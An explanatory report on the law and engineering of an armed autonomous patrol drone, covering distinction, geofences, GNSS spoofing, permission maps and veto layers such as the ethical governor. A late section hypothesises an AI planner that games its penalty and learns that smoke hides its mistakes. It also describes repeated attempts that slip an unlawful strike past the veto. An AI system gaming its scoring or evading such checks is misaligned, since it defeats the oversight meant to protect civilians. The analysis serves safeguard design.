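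The ICRC doubts that an autonomous weapon could recognise surrender. There is no single agreed sign of surrender. France and Belgium read a white flag as surrender, while the US and Canada read it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle and one preparing to shoulder it may look much the same to a sensor. If autonomous weapons cannot recognise people who are out of the fight, using them in large numbers against people could also breach Article 40, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

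Wood replies that the burden of making a surrender clear falls on the person surrendering, and that machines can reliably recognise patterns such as raised hands and a weapon on the ground. A wounded man who keeps fighting remains a lawful target. Whom an attacker "should" recognise as incapacitated depends on what the attacker can reasonably know. Wood relies on the Rendulic Rule, from the war crimes trial known as the Hostages Case, under which courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench may hear screams, while the pilot of a fast jet making repeated passes can hardly ever tell who is wounded, yet the law does not forbid air attacks for that reason.

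A drone that circles a market with a good camera can watch one man for several minutes, so its users may be expected to notice more than a jet pilot would. Fitting a worse camera does not obviously release the owner from the duty, because Article 57 also governs the choice of equipment. Wood accepts that an autonomous weapon's distance from the fighting and the quality of its sensors affect where and when anyone may use it.

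### Judging every strike before take-off

A soldier looking at the truck can apply all these rules to it, but a commander who launches an autonomous patrol at ten o'clock doesn't yet know what it will encounter. The ICRC's demand that she judge every possible strike at activation follows from the premises that people must make the legal assessments and that nobody intervenes afterwards.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that a foreseeable mistake can make the whole deployment of an autonomous weapon unlawful. If the person activating the weapon expects civilian vehicles in the area to set it off, activating it is an indiscriminate attack under Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, even if none of them passes that day. The ICRC also considers it indiscriminate to activate the weapon without knowing what might set it off, which it compares to "blind firing".

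This reasoning depends on when an attack begins and how many attacks occur during a patrol. Article 49 defines attacks only as "acts of violence against the adversary". The ICRC treats each target that the weapon selects and strikes as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. It points to the treaty rules on landmines, which impose several duties when soldiers lay a mine, not when someone steps on it. But it acknowledges that states and lawyers disagree on what constitutes an attack.

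An enemy radar is a military objective by nature, so if the commander stores its profile, whatever matches it later will almost certainly still be a military objective. Utility trucks become military objectives when enemy soldiers take them over, but a profile of those trucks could also match the trucks of families fleeing the fighting. The ICRC therefore considers it difficult or impossible to ensure that an autonomous weapon strikes only military objectives unless they are military by nature. It is even more doubtful about using such weapons against people, whose behaviour varies too much for a stored profile to capture.

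Allowing the drone to strike only tanks would largely solve the problem of distinction, but not that of proportionality. The drone could correctly identify a tank parked beside a crowded market and still kill dozens of shoppers by striking it. Besides limits on area and duration, the ICRC therefore wants to cap the number of strikes and to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians. The armed patrol could hardly ever meet that last condition over the market towns of the Delta Corridor.

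### Whether distinction can support a ban

Wood thinks that critics of autonomous weapons expect too much of the rule of distinction. The rule governs attacks, which are human acts. Rifles and bombs cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, but they are lawful because the people who use them must do so. In Wood's view, an autonomous weapon merely carries out a process that a person has started. Its limitations may rule out particular deployments, and in some places nearly all of them, but the rule of distinction cannot justify banning all autonomous weapons.

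Wood supports this with an invented case. An enemy command centre in a city has five to ten civilians among its staff, and is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker has a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, and a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The attacker knows in advance that the drone would probably kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that using the drone is lawful, and that using the bomb would be unlawful because it would kill more civilians for the same result.

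The ICRC's paper doesn't discuss this case, but its reasoning implies the opposite conclusion. If every person the drone selects is the target of a separate attack, then each cleaner it shoots is a civilian under attack, and the commander expected this to happen. Wood counts the whole operation as one attack on the command centre, so the cleaners' deaths are incidental harm to be weighed under the proportionality rule. Wood applies the same reasoning to an anti-tank weapon that may hit construction vehicles. Using it could be lawful if destroying the enemy armour is important enough and no more discriminate weapon is available.

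The ICRC and Wood both hold people responsible for the weapon's strikes, and both regard the decision to deploy it as the legally important moment. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban some autonomous weapons, but it does not claim that existing law forbids all of them. The two also differ on unpredictability. The ICRC considers a weapon likely to be unlawful in any setting if it keeps learning after activation, so that it applies force in ways its user didn't foresee, while Wood asks whether a weapon is predictable enough for a given mission.

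Wood's argument about the command centre is the more convincing one. A reading of the law that favours the bomb over the drone is hard to reconcile with a duty to minimise civilian deaths. In that case, though, a person chose the building, knew roughly who was inside and could confine the drone to it. The commander of an armed patrol sends it along a road to look for anything that matches a profile, so it is much harder to say which military objective a mistaken strike was incidental to. Wood also warns that an autonomous weapon without limits of time and place could endanger large areas. On either view, the commander would have to restrict the patrol heavily before arming it.

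### What the armed patrol has to do

Rules of engagement can turn some of these duties into instructions that software can check. The duty not to attack if the harm would be excessive requires judgement, but a drone can follow the order "Do not fire within 300 metres of the market before two o'clock" using a map and a clock. The order is cruder than the law and will sometimes spare a lawful target, such as a tank parked between the stalls, but it keeps the drone out of some of the situations where the legal question is hardest. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, the text under negotiation in March 2026 included similar measures, such as a defined perimeter and a restriction to military objects.

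The table lists what the armed patrol would need. "Orders" marks restrictions that a careful operator might add, and the other entries give the legal basis. If a situation requires a judgement of context that no person can make, the safest order is to hold fire.

| Kind of requirement | Required behaviour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time | Keep to peacetime rules on force until a named person changes the setting | Right to life; orders |
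| Place and time | Fire only inside a mapped area and during set hours, short enough for the commander to foresee what will be there | Articles 51 and 57, as the ICRC reads them |
| Place and time | Hold fire near markets, schools and roads that civilians are using to flee | Article 57; orders |
| Place and time | Stop after a set number of strikes, and hold fire whenever the link is down | Orders |
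| Kind of object | Select only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars | Article 52, as the ICRC reads it |
| Kind of object | Never select a person as a target | Orders; the ICRC doubts that the law leaves room for it |
| Kind of object | Never strike places of worship, dams or irrigation works on a stored list | Articles 53, 54 and 56, with their exceptions removed by orders |
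| Judgement of context | Decide whether an armed conflict exists, and with whom | Geneva Conventions |
| Judgement of context | Decide whether a civilian truck is in military use now | Article 52 |
| Judgement of context | Decide whether an armed man is a combatant or is taking a direct part in hostilities | Articles 50 and 51 |
| Judgement of context | Decide whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether a change on the ground means calling off the attack | Articles 51 and 57 |
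| Judgement of context | Decide whether a man is surrendering or too badly hurt to fight | Article 41 |

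## Limits of place and time loaded before launch

The drone needs only a map and a clock to obey several of the patrol's limits, such as staying behind a line or holding fire after two o'clock. Engineers can load both before take-off, and neither depends on a radio link. These limits are therefore the easiest to build, but the map is of little use if the drone has its own position wrong.

### How a geofence works

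A geofence is a boundary stored in the drone's software, usually as a list of coordinates. The software repeatedly estimates the drone's position and calculates its distance from the boundary. If the drone enters a buffer zone on its side of the boundary, the software overrides the planned route and slows, stops or turns the drone.

*GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) describes a cheap geofence for small quadcopters, with a buffer 1 km deep. In simulation, the drone slowed and descended steadily across the buffer and stopped exactly at the boundary, even from a starting speed of 50 metres a second (180 km/h). On real hardware, satellite positioning was accurate to within two metres, and the system took about a second to respond. At top speed the drone would travel about 50 metres in that second, which is tolerable in a 1 km buffer.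 The researchers have not yet flown the slowing controller on a real aircraft, and they leave resistance to false satellite signals for later work.

A drone that patrols for six hours probably has fixed wings, so it has to turn at a boundary rather than stop in mid-air as a quadcopter can. The radius of a level turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the airspeed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 50 metres a second and a 30-degree bank, the radius is about 440 metres. A drone flying straight at the boundary gets that much closer before it is flying parallel to it, so it has to start turning at least 440 metres away. At twice the speed and the same bank angle, it would need four times the distance.

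### A simple controller that takes over

The software that plans the drone's route may include machine learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends checking such software during operation as well as before, because realistic systems cannot yet be fully verified. The standard form of this approach, called runtime assurance, is the Simplex architecture, in which engineers pair a capable but unverified controller with a simple backup that they can verify. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that a monitor switches to the backup when the aircraft nears an unsafe state.

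Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report flight tests of a smoother version on a modified F-16 fighter. Their backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. During the flight, the software simulates what would happen if the aircraft began that turn immediately, and finds the smallest safety margin, h, along the simulated path. It then blends the two sets of commands:

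command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how sharply the backup takes over. Far from the fence, h is large and λ is close to zero, so the pilot flies normally. As the margin shrinks to zero, λ rises to one and the backup has full control. A human flew these tests, but the pilot could also be an AI system.

The theorems behind the design prove that if the backup turn is safe at the start, it will always remain safe, whatever the pilot commands. The proof assumes that the aircraft behaves like the mathematical model, which treats it as a point mass and ignores wind. It also assumes that the aircraft is safe after the turn and that the software has the correct position.

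Over five flights in September 2024, a test pilot tried to cross the geofence and break the altitude and g-force limits. The system passed all 14 test points, and the aircraft never crossed the geofence. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumes. A strong wind could similarly make the aircraft move differently from the model's prediction at a geofence.

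*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) proves a related result for a backup that circles. If the centre of the circle is far enough inside the fence, the aircraft never crosses the fence. The test was a simulation.

Runtime assurance lets a patrol drone use an unreliable planner without relying on it to respect the border. The drone will stay inside the fence even if the planner is badly wrong, as long as its position reading is correct and the backup controller has enough room to act.

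### How a clock disarms a weapon

A time window works best if the weapon is disarmed by default. The software permits release only between a start time and an end time, so a crashed computer or a failed clock leaves the weapon disarmed. A bomb that takes 30 seconds to fall must be released at least 30 seconds before the window closes.

Weapons law already contains limits of this kind. The ICRC cites a 1907 convention that required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. Later rules restricted how long some landmines could stay live.

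An enemy cannot jam an onboard clock, but may be able to reset it if the drone takes its time from satellites. Russia broadcasts false positions and false times, the latter sometimes wrong by years or decades, which can crash a drone's software, according to Mediafax's *Rusia a găsit o modalitate de a direcționa dronele către Europa*, a summary of a Telegraph article. A false time could also let the drone resume surveillance after its permitted period had ended. The drone can avoid this by counting the seconds since take-off and ignoring satellite time. Over a six-hour patrol, an ordinary quartz clock should drift by less than a second.

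### What to do when the link drops

The owner has to decide before take-off what the drone will do if it loses its radio link. The usual choices are to return, circle, land or continue.

Returning to base takes the drone out of disputed airspace, but most drones rely on satellite positioning to return automatically, as *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) points out. Jamming may cut the satellite signals along with the radio. *Towards a Self-rescuing System for UAVs Under GNSS Attack* (2024) proposes recording the outward route with other sensors and flying it in reverse, with a correction for wind. The researchers collected their outdoor data on ten flights within 300 metres of the operator, so the method is far from ready to bring a drone back from a border patrol.

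Circling gives the link time to recover. It also uses fuel, and a wind of 10 metres a second will carry the circle 600 metres downwind every minute unless the autopilot corrects for it. Landing makes sense for a quadcopter over an empty field, but in the disputed strip it could injure somebody, and whoever reached the drone first would get its recordings. Continuing keeps the surveillance going, but the position error keeps growing and nobody can answer an intercepting pilot.

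A reasonable instruction for the patrol would be to disarm the weapon at once, circle well inside the fence for a few minutes, then fly home while the position estimate is still good.

### Twenty minutes without satellites

In the patrol's second event, the drone loses both its radio link and its satellite position close to the boundary. Suppose its position error grows by 30 metres a minute. After 20 minutes, the drone could be 600 metres from its estimated position, so it needs a buffer of at least 600 metres for that error alone.

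The drone also needs room to turn, which takes another 440 metres at 50 metres a second and a 30-degree bank. A wind of 10 metres a second towards the border adds about 150 metres during the turn, and a one-second delay adds 60. This brings the total to about 1,250 metres. All these figures are illustrative.

The buffer can start small and grow. On the same assumptions, it begins at 650 metres and widens by 30 metres a minute. A drone flying parallel to the border would have to turn away after about 12 minutes at a distance of 1 km, or after 45 minutes at 2 km.

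Real drift rates vary widely, even among inertial navigation systems, which estimate position by adding up the readings of the drone's motion sensors. Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS*, flew a very high-grade inertial system on a light aircraft in Australia without satellite input, supplying it with either airspeed alone or the aircraft's three-dimensional velocity. The last column below applies the same percentage error to the 60 km the patrol drone would cover in 20 minutes. This conversion is rough because drift is not strictly proportional to distance.

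| Help given to the inertial system | Distance flown | Error at the end | Same percentage of 60 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full velocity | 365 km | 319 m | about 50 m |
| Full velocity, another flight | 420 km | 5.1 km | about 730 m |
| Airspeed only | 365 km | 19.3 km | about 3.2 km |
| Airspeed only, high altitude | 300 km | 40 km | about 8 km |

The illustrative 600 metres is optimistic for a drone that has only an airspeed sensor. Muradoğlu and colleagues treat full velocity data as the best case, and say that an aircraft cut off from satellites would have to rely on its airspeed sensors. A small drone would probably also carry a much cheaper inertial system.

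Wind explains much of the difference. Amiri (2026) notes in *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* that estimating speed over the ground requires information about the wind as well as the airspeed. A drift of 30 metres a minute corresponds to a speed error of half a metre a second, while an unmeasured wind of 10 metres a second would produce an error of 600 metres in a minute. Amiri also warns that the estimated track can have the right shape but be in the wrong place.

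Drift also does not grow at a constant rate. *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (2026) used a constant-rate rule in its navigation software and acknowledges that the rule overstates the uncertainty after short outages and understates it after long ones. A buffer that widens by a fixed amount each minute would therefore be least reliable late in an outage, when the drone needs it most.

Fresh position fixes from the ground below can stop the error from growing. Muradoğlu and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the system, reduced the 19.3 km error to 515 metres by matching magnetic readings against a map of variations in the Earth's magnetic field. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) matched the shape of the terrain instead. In one flight, the researchers deliberately gave the software a wrong starting position, and it corrected the position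 to within about four metres after the drone passed some trees. Elsewhere the compass was wrong by up to 30 degrees, enough to put a drone half a kilometre off course for every kilometre flown. The software could correct this only where the ground had enough distinctive features. Systems that rely on seeing the terrain could fail in fog or over flat fields, and good magnetic maps do not exist everywhere.

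### False signals

Jamming blocks the satellite signals with noise. The receiver then reports no position, and the software can respond by widening the buffer or flying the drone home. Spoofing is more dangerous because the receiver accepts counterfeit signals and reports a wrong position as if it were correct.

Russian operators often combine jamming and spoofing, according to Mediafax. They first jam the drone's receiver until it loses the real satellites and starts searching for a signal. Then they transmit a stronger fake signal that makes a Ukrainian drone's position appear much deeper inside Russia than it is, so the drone heads west to correct its course and enters NATO airspace. Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026) reports that Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of 450 km.

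The same trick would also work on a drone with a geofence. If false signals place the patrol drone on the far side of its boundary, the software will make it turn. By choosing the false position, the enemy can influence which way the drone turns and perhaps push it across the real border. Runtime assurance would not prevent this, because the backup controller would be using the same false position.

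A drone can detect some false satellite positions by comparing them with its inertial position and raising an alarm if the two diverge. Inertial systems drift, so the alarm has to tolerate some disagreement, and *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) warns that an attacker can imitate natural drift and stay below the threshold. Many inertial systems also correct themselves from satellites at intervals, and *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes how false fixes then corrupt them too. Suppose the alarm tolerates 30 metres of disagreement a minute and the attacker shifts the position by 25 metres a minute. If each correction resets the comparison, the drone will be 3 km off course after two hours without raising an alarm.

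There are better defences. Some newer Ukrainian drones carry antennas that filter out false signals, Defense News reports. Researchers have also had some success detecting slow spoofing from its effect on a drone's planning software. The patrol drone would be safest if it ignored satellites near a jammed border and calculated its uncertainty from the last fix there was good reason to trust, though it would then need the wide buffers described above.

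An armed drone that has the wrong position can apply a lawful target profile in the wrong country. After Ukrainian drones hit an oil depot near Rēzekne in Latvia in May 2026, the Latvian officer Modris Kairišs suggested that they had been programmed to look for targets resembling the depot's tanks. A drone whose navigation wrongly places it over Russia could attack a similar-looking site in Latvia, according to UNIAN's *Українські дрони могли помилково атакувати нафтобазу в Латвії через ШІ* (2026). Nobody has confirmed the theory. If it is right, the recognition software worked roughly as intended, but the check on the drone's location failed.

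### Carey's map of permissions

The fence described so far is a single line. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (August 2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, proposes that commanders cover the whole battlefield with such lines, each tied to what a drone may do on its own.

Carey starts from the premise that human approval of every strike cannot be the main safeguard in modern war. Approval needs a working link, time to decide and an operator who can pay attention. In Ukraine, jamming regularly cuts the link, and operators say that targets come faster than they can properly review them. Carey regards approving a machine's choices within seconds as a formality, but accepts that approval can still work in calmer conditions or with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam. However, such cables reach only about 20 km.

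Carey therefore moves the human decision to before the flight, when commanders have time to think:

1. Certifiers rate each type of drone for each task, for example attacking tanks without supervision. The rating reflects how confident they are that it can do the task properly.
2. Commanders divide the area into cells, classify the risk in each one, and set a ceiling on how much autonomy a drone may use there.
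3. Each permission has a start time and an expiry time.
4. The drone carries the map with it and changes mode by itself when it crosses a line or a set time arrives.
5. When a permission expires, the drone falls back to its most restrictive mode until somebody loads a new one.

In the Delta Corridor, a commander might allow a drone with the right rating to attack tanks on an empty stretch of road between ten and eleven o'clock. A cell with a hospital would have a lower ceiling, so a drone there would need either a higher rating or direct human control. Over the market, the commander could permit only surveillance.

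Carey points out that militaries already limit force by place and time. In a kill box, a marked block of the battlefield, commanders permit attacks only at set times. No-fire areas protect particular places. On warships with the Aegis defence system, commanders choose in advance how much the system may do by itself against each kind of threat.

These precedents show that commanders can draw such maps, but they are weaker evidence that a map can replace a person at the moment of attack. A pilot who enters an active kill box still has to identify a target before firing. Carey also cites declared minefields, which are a closer match because a mine also goes off without anyone's approval. In 1996, states agreed to fence and monitor minefields and to limit how long mines stayed active, but the ICRC recalls that a large majority of states soon judged these measures insufficient for mines triggered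 by people, and banned those mines in 1997.

### When the map is wrong

The first difficulty is that navigation systems drift, which causes errors in a drone's estimate of its position. Carey replies that engineers can measure how fast a system drifts, and that nobody should certify a drone for autonomous use in a cell if its position error could exceed the error allowed in that cell.

That is a good answer, though it shrinks the usable area considerably. If the drone's position could be wrong by 600 metres in a square cell 2 km across, the drone is certain to be inside only while its estimated position is at least 600 metres from every edge. That leaves a square 800 metres across, or 16 per cent of the cell. If the error grows by 30 metres a minute, the usable area disappears after about 33 minutes. No-fire areas have to be extended on every side by the same error. The answer also does little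 about spoofing, when the position may be badly wrong even though the calculated error is small.

A more serious problem is that the legal judgement recorded in the map can go out of date. A commander may correctly classify a road as empty at nine o'clock, and by half past ten families may be driving along it to escape the fighting. The drone would still be acting within its permission. The ICRC says the risk of such changes grows with the size of the area and the length of the operation. It expects attackers to keep gathering information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack.

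Carey concedes that keeping the map accurate as the battle moves is "the real work", and that certification will never be perfect. But military staffs already gather the intelligence such maps would need. Carey also expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells in real time, and would welcome machines drafting the maps as long as people make the final designations.

An updated map helps only if it reaches the drone. Carey objects to relying only on pre-selected programs partly because a commander cannot change them without a link, and the same is true of the map. During jamming, only the expiry time protects the families on the road, so the window has to be shorter than the time civilians would need to arrive. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 10 km in ten minutes, so an hour is far too long over most of the Delta Corridor unless soldiers control the roads. Software on board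 could reclassify the cell in flight, but then no person would have approved the new designation, and civilians' safety would again depend on whether the software can recognise them.

If a drone needs approval for each strike and holds fire whenever its link fails, jamming prevents the strike but does not remove the safeguard. Carey therefore goes too far in arguing that a safeguard which works only in ideal conditions is worse than none. The real objection is military, because the enemy could prevent strikes by jamming the link. Whether that is acceptable depends on where the drone is. Carey's map could allow strikes without a link over open sea or an evacuated stretch of front, with fairly little risk to civilians, but holding fire is the safer rule over market towns.

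### Which requirements these limits cover

With a map and a clock, the drone can carry out most of the patrol's measurable duties that concern place and time. It can stay behind the chosen line, stop its cameras over listed places, and fire only inside a mapped area at set hours. A timer can delete old footage, a counter can enforce the limit on the number of strikes, and a link monitor can make the drone hold fire when it loses contact.

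An expiry time would also help with the switch between peacetime and wartime rules. Permission to use wartime rules could lapse unless a named person renews it, so a drone that loses contact would eventually return to the stricter peacetime rules.

A drone cannot use these limits to tell whether a vehicle in the permitted area is a tank or a tractor, who is using a truck, or whether a strike would cause excessive harm. Many of these questions don't arise in a cell without civilians, but enemy soldiers can surrender or be wounded there too, and the limits would not protect them while the cell is active.

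## Legal rules written as software that can block an attack

A veto layer is separate software that checks each attack a drone's planner proposes against stored rules and blocks any attack that breaks one. It overrides the planner's decision to fire, much as a geofence overrides the planner when the drone gets too close to a boundary. Besides place and time, the rules can cover what the target is and how many civilians are near it, as long as another source supplies those facts.

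### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan produced the founding design at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2009, with funding from the US Army Research Office. They called it an ethical governor, after the mechanical governor that kept steam engines within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that decides what the drone does and the controls that carry out those decisions, so a command to fire has to pass through it.

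The governor stores each rule as a "constraint", a short record containing a logical condition, a plain English description, the rule's origin and a switch that makes it active or inactive. For example, the constraint protecting cultural property applies when the drone has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Constraints from the laws of war go in a long-term store, and changing them requires two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go in a short-term store.

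Every constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation. A prohibition rules out an attack, while an obligation is an order to make one, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". The governor permits fire only if both halves of this test hold:

every active prohibition is false, and at least one active obligation is true

The software also requires an obligation to attack, although the law of war permits attacks on military objectives without requiring them. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan explain in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that they want every strike to be traceable to an order that a person has accepted. Before launch, the operator has to read each obligation on a screen and tick a box beside it. Only a human may override a prohibition, and that person first sees a warning and takes responsibility for the override.

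A drone with no obligations loaded cannot fire at all. But if somebody forgets to include a prohibition, the drone may attack something it should have spared, because the governor allows any attack that an order covers and no prohibition forbids.

For each proposed attack, the governor works through the following steps:

1. It confirms that the drone has authority to use lethal force, that military necessity exists and that somebody has accepted responsibility.
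2. It compares the certainty of the target's identification with a threshold set before the mission.
3. It checks the prohibitions.
4. It checks the obligations.
5. It looks for a weapon and a release point that would cause an acceptable amount of collateral damage.

If any step fails, the drone does not fire. If a constraint blocked the attack, the governor also reports which one to the planner, so that the planner can propose a different action. If a target has surrendered or been wounded, a separate branch of the governor reclassifies him as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner, but the governor depends on other software to detect his condition.

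### How the governor picks a weapon

The collateral damage estimate starts from a grade for military necessity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A table then sets the most damage allowed at each grade: none at grade 1, low at grade 2, medium at grades 3 and 4, and high at grade 5. The designers made these values up for the demonstration. Because "high" is the top category, once somebody grades a target 5, no amount of collateral damage will block the strike.

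The weapon data were also hypothetical. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, the designers gave a chain gun a 2 per cent chance of success, a Hellfire missile 20 per cent and a 500-pound guided bomb 90 per cent. Civilians might be hurt within one foot, 20 feet and 2,000 feet respectively.

The software starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards points that would break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and structural damage for the rest, and keeps the point with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the target's grade, the software moves on to a less effective weapon. If no weapon is left, the drone does not fire.

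As written, this search stops at the first weapon that passes. It finds the least harmful place to drop the bomb but doesn't check whether a missile would do less harm, even though Article 57 also covers the choice of weapon. A missile that usually fails may not be a feasible substitute for a bomb that usually works, but the procedure doesn't compare the two.

### The cemetery and the convoy

The designers demonstrated the governor in a simulator. A fixed-wing drone flew a set route with permission to attack enemy soldiers and vehicles inside two marked zones. The designers set the drone's controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could stop it from attacking.

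In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside a permitted zone and the software has identified them, but the governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The presence of mourners does not affect the decision. If the funeral were in an open field, that prohibition would not apply, and the governor would need information about which mourners were civilians.

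In the other scenario, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. The orders require an attack on convoys. The governor rejects a release point at which the bomb would damage the hospital and finds another that would leave both buildings undamaged. It then permits the strike, although anyone in the taxi may die.

These runs showed that stored rules can restrain a controller that always tries to fire, and that the software applies the rules in the right order. The simulation supplied nearly all the other information, including the identification of the soldiers as soldiers, the location of the hospital, the necessity grade and the weapon data. The designers called accurate identification a major assumption of their research, though they expected engineers to achieve it eventually.

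### Learned perception joined to explicit tests

A later design combines machine learning with explicit formulas. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers outlined it in a position paper, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, and published a fuller framework in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2023. Machine learning would handle tasks such as recognising objects and predicting an attack's effects. The formulas would then apply the law, so that an investigator could see afterwards why the system had accepted a strike.

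The framework follows the steps that NATO commanders use to plan attacks. It relies on two quantities, military advantage and incidental harm, meaning harm to civilians and their property. In the position paper, an attack is proportionate if

incidental harm ÷ military advantage ≤ p

where p is the highest ratio that does not count as excessive. The 2023 version applies these filters to every possible attack:

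| Test | What it takes as input | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | The possible attacks, with details of target and weapon | Attacks aimed at civilians, civilian objects or people out of the fight |
| Choice of target, Article 57(3) | Expected advantage and harm for each attack | Attacks where another target offers the same advantage for less harm |
| Proportionality | Expected advantage and harm, and p | Attacks with excessive harm |
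| Minimising harm | Expected advantage and harm for each attack | Everything except the attack with the best balance of the two |
| Commander's goals | The minimum results the commander wants | Attacks that achieve too little |
| Treaties | Weapon details and a list of what is banned | Attacks with forbidden weapons |

"Expected" here means a probability-weighted average. An attack with a one-in-ten chance of killing 40 people and no other risk therefore scores the same as one certain to kill four. The law refers to harm that "may be expected", but it does not require commanders to average in this way, and many would treat the two attacks differently.

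Nobody has built the whole system. Its designers specified the parts and how they connect, and cited experiments on some of the legal tests. They assumed a working distinction filter, although they acknowledged that telling a military aircraft from a civilian one would be much easier for software than recognising a civilian taking part in hostilities. They thought the main difficulty was scoring each outcome for advantage and harm, which engineers could do by writing a formula or by training software on outcomes that people had already scored.

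The 2023 version also appears to contain a mistake. It replaces harm with a score for civilian well-being, which falls as harm rises, and an attack passes the proportionality test if its military advantage is no more than p times that score. Suppose p is 1 and the civilian score is 5. An attack with an advantage of 4 passes, while one with an advantage of 6 fails, even though both do the same harm to civilians. Software written from this formula would therefore block militarily valuable strikes and approve ones with no military value. Under the law, and in the earlier position paper, a greater military advantage makes an attack easier to justify.

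### The truck goes through the veto layer

Suppose the armed patrol drone finds the truck beside the market at four o'clock. The strict orders set out earlier limit the drone to objects such as tanks and radars and forbid it to fire near markets. Under those orders, the veto layer blocks the attack at once, and it needs only a map and a label for the object.

The table shows what the legal tests themselves would require if the commander instead removed those limits and ordered attacks on enemy supply trucks. It combines checks from both designs and uses invented figures.

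| Check | Number someone must supply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the truck inside the permitted area and hours? | **Coordinates, times and a margin for position error** | Pass |
| Is it a truck? | **Minimum confidence: 0.90** | Pass, at 0.93 |
| Is the enemy using it? | **Minimum confidence: 0.90** | Pass only if intelligence staff supply a figure, say 0.92 |
| Is it too close to a protected site? | **Minimum distance: 200 metres** | Pass, with the nearest school 400 metres away |
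| Do the orders require this attack? | None | Pass |
| What is the military advantage? | **Score out of 5: 2** | 2 |
| How many civilians would die? | **Chance of death for each person in the blast area: 25 per cent** | 12 people, so 3 expected deaths |
| Is that excessive? | **p, in deaths per point of advantage: 1** | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, so block |
| Would waiting do less harm? | **Chance of finding the truck later on an open road: 60 per cent** | Yes, so wait |
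| Is anyone out of the fight? | **Minimum confidence that a man is wounded or surrendering** | Depends on the figure |
| Has anything changed? | **Seconds between checks** | Repeat until release |

The proportionality check narrowly blocks the strike. If a staff officer had scored the truck 3 instead of 2, the ratio would have been exactly 1 and the attack would have passed. Raising p to 2 or lowering each person's chance of death to 15 per cent would also have allowed it. The drone's camera can count the people it sees, but not those under the awnings, and it cannot measure the truck's military value or p.

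The governor's rule protects the wounded man if he is the target and the software recognises his condition. But if the target is the truck he is standing beside, his death would be incidental to the attack. The proportionality rule counts only civilians, and he is a fighter, so the designers have to decide whether to count his death.

The last check works only while someone or something can still stop the weapon. On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft released a guided bomb at a railway bridge in Serbia. Less than a second before impact, the pilot saw a passenger train come into view, too late to divert the bomb. He then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, which also hit the train. At least ten people died, according to a committee that reviewed the bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A veto layer could have kept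 the first bomb from hitting the train only if it had detected the train earlier, but a rule against firing again until the bridge was clear could have stopped the second.

### Why a penalty is weaker than a veto

Designers could instead try to train the planner itself to avoid unlawful strikes. A common method is to award points for results the designers want and deduct points for results they do not want. The planner learns whichever behaviour scores best.

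Suppose an unlawful strike earns 10 points and carries a 50-point penalty if detected, but the scoring system detects only one in ten such strikes. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 50 = 5 points, which leaves an average net gain of 5 points per strike.

A penalty above 100 would remove the profit in this case. In general, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection, and both can change. A target worth 40 points would need a penalty above 400. If the planner learned that smoke hides its mistakes, and the chance of detection fell to one in a hundred, the ordinary 10-point target would need a penalty above 1,000.

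Very large penalties also cause problems, because the scoring system will sometimes penalize lawful strikes by mistake. If it did so one time in twenty, a penalty of 1,000 would subtract an average of 50 points per lawful strike, more than the 10 points gained. The planner would learn never to fire, and its owners would probably lower the penalty.

The veto layer blocks any strike it recognises as unlawful, however highly the planner scores it. But if it recognises only one unlawful strike in ten, it will block only one in ten. The ethical governor reduces this problem by permitting fire only if the drone can identify the target confidently and an order covers it. Prohibitions don't protect against missing information in this way, because a clinic that isn't on the map will not trigger the rule about hospitals.

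Repeated attempts can also get an unlawful attack past the veto, because the governor reassesses the evidence every time the controller proposes an attack. If an unlawful attack had a 5 per cent chance of approval on each try, and the tries were independent, the chance of at least one approval in 20 tries would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The real figure would probably be lower, because successive images from one camera tend to share the same errors. Designers could still make a refusal stand for that target until a person reconsiders it or new information arrives.

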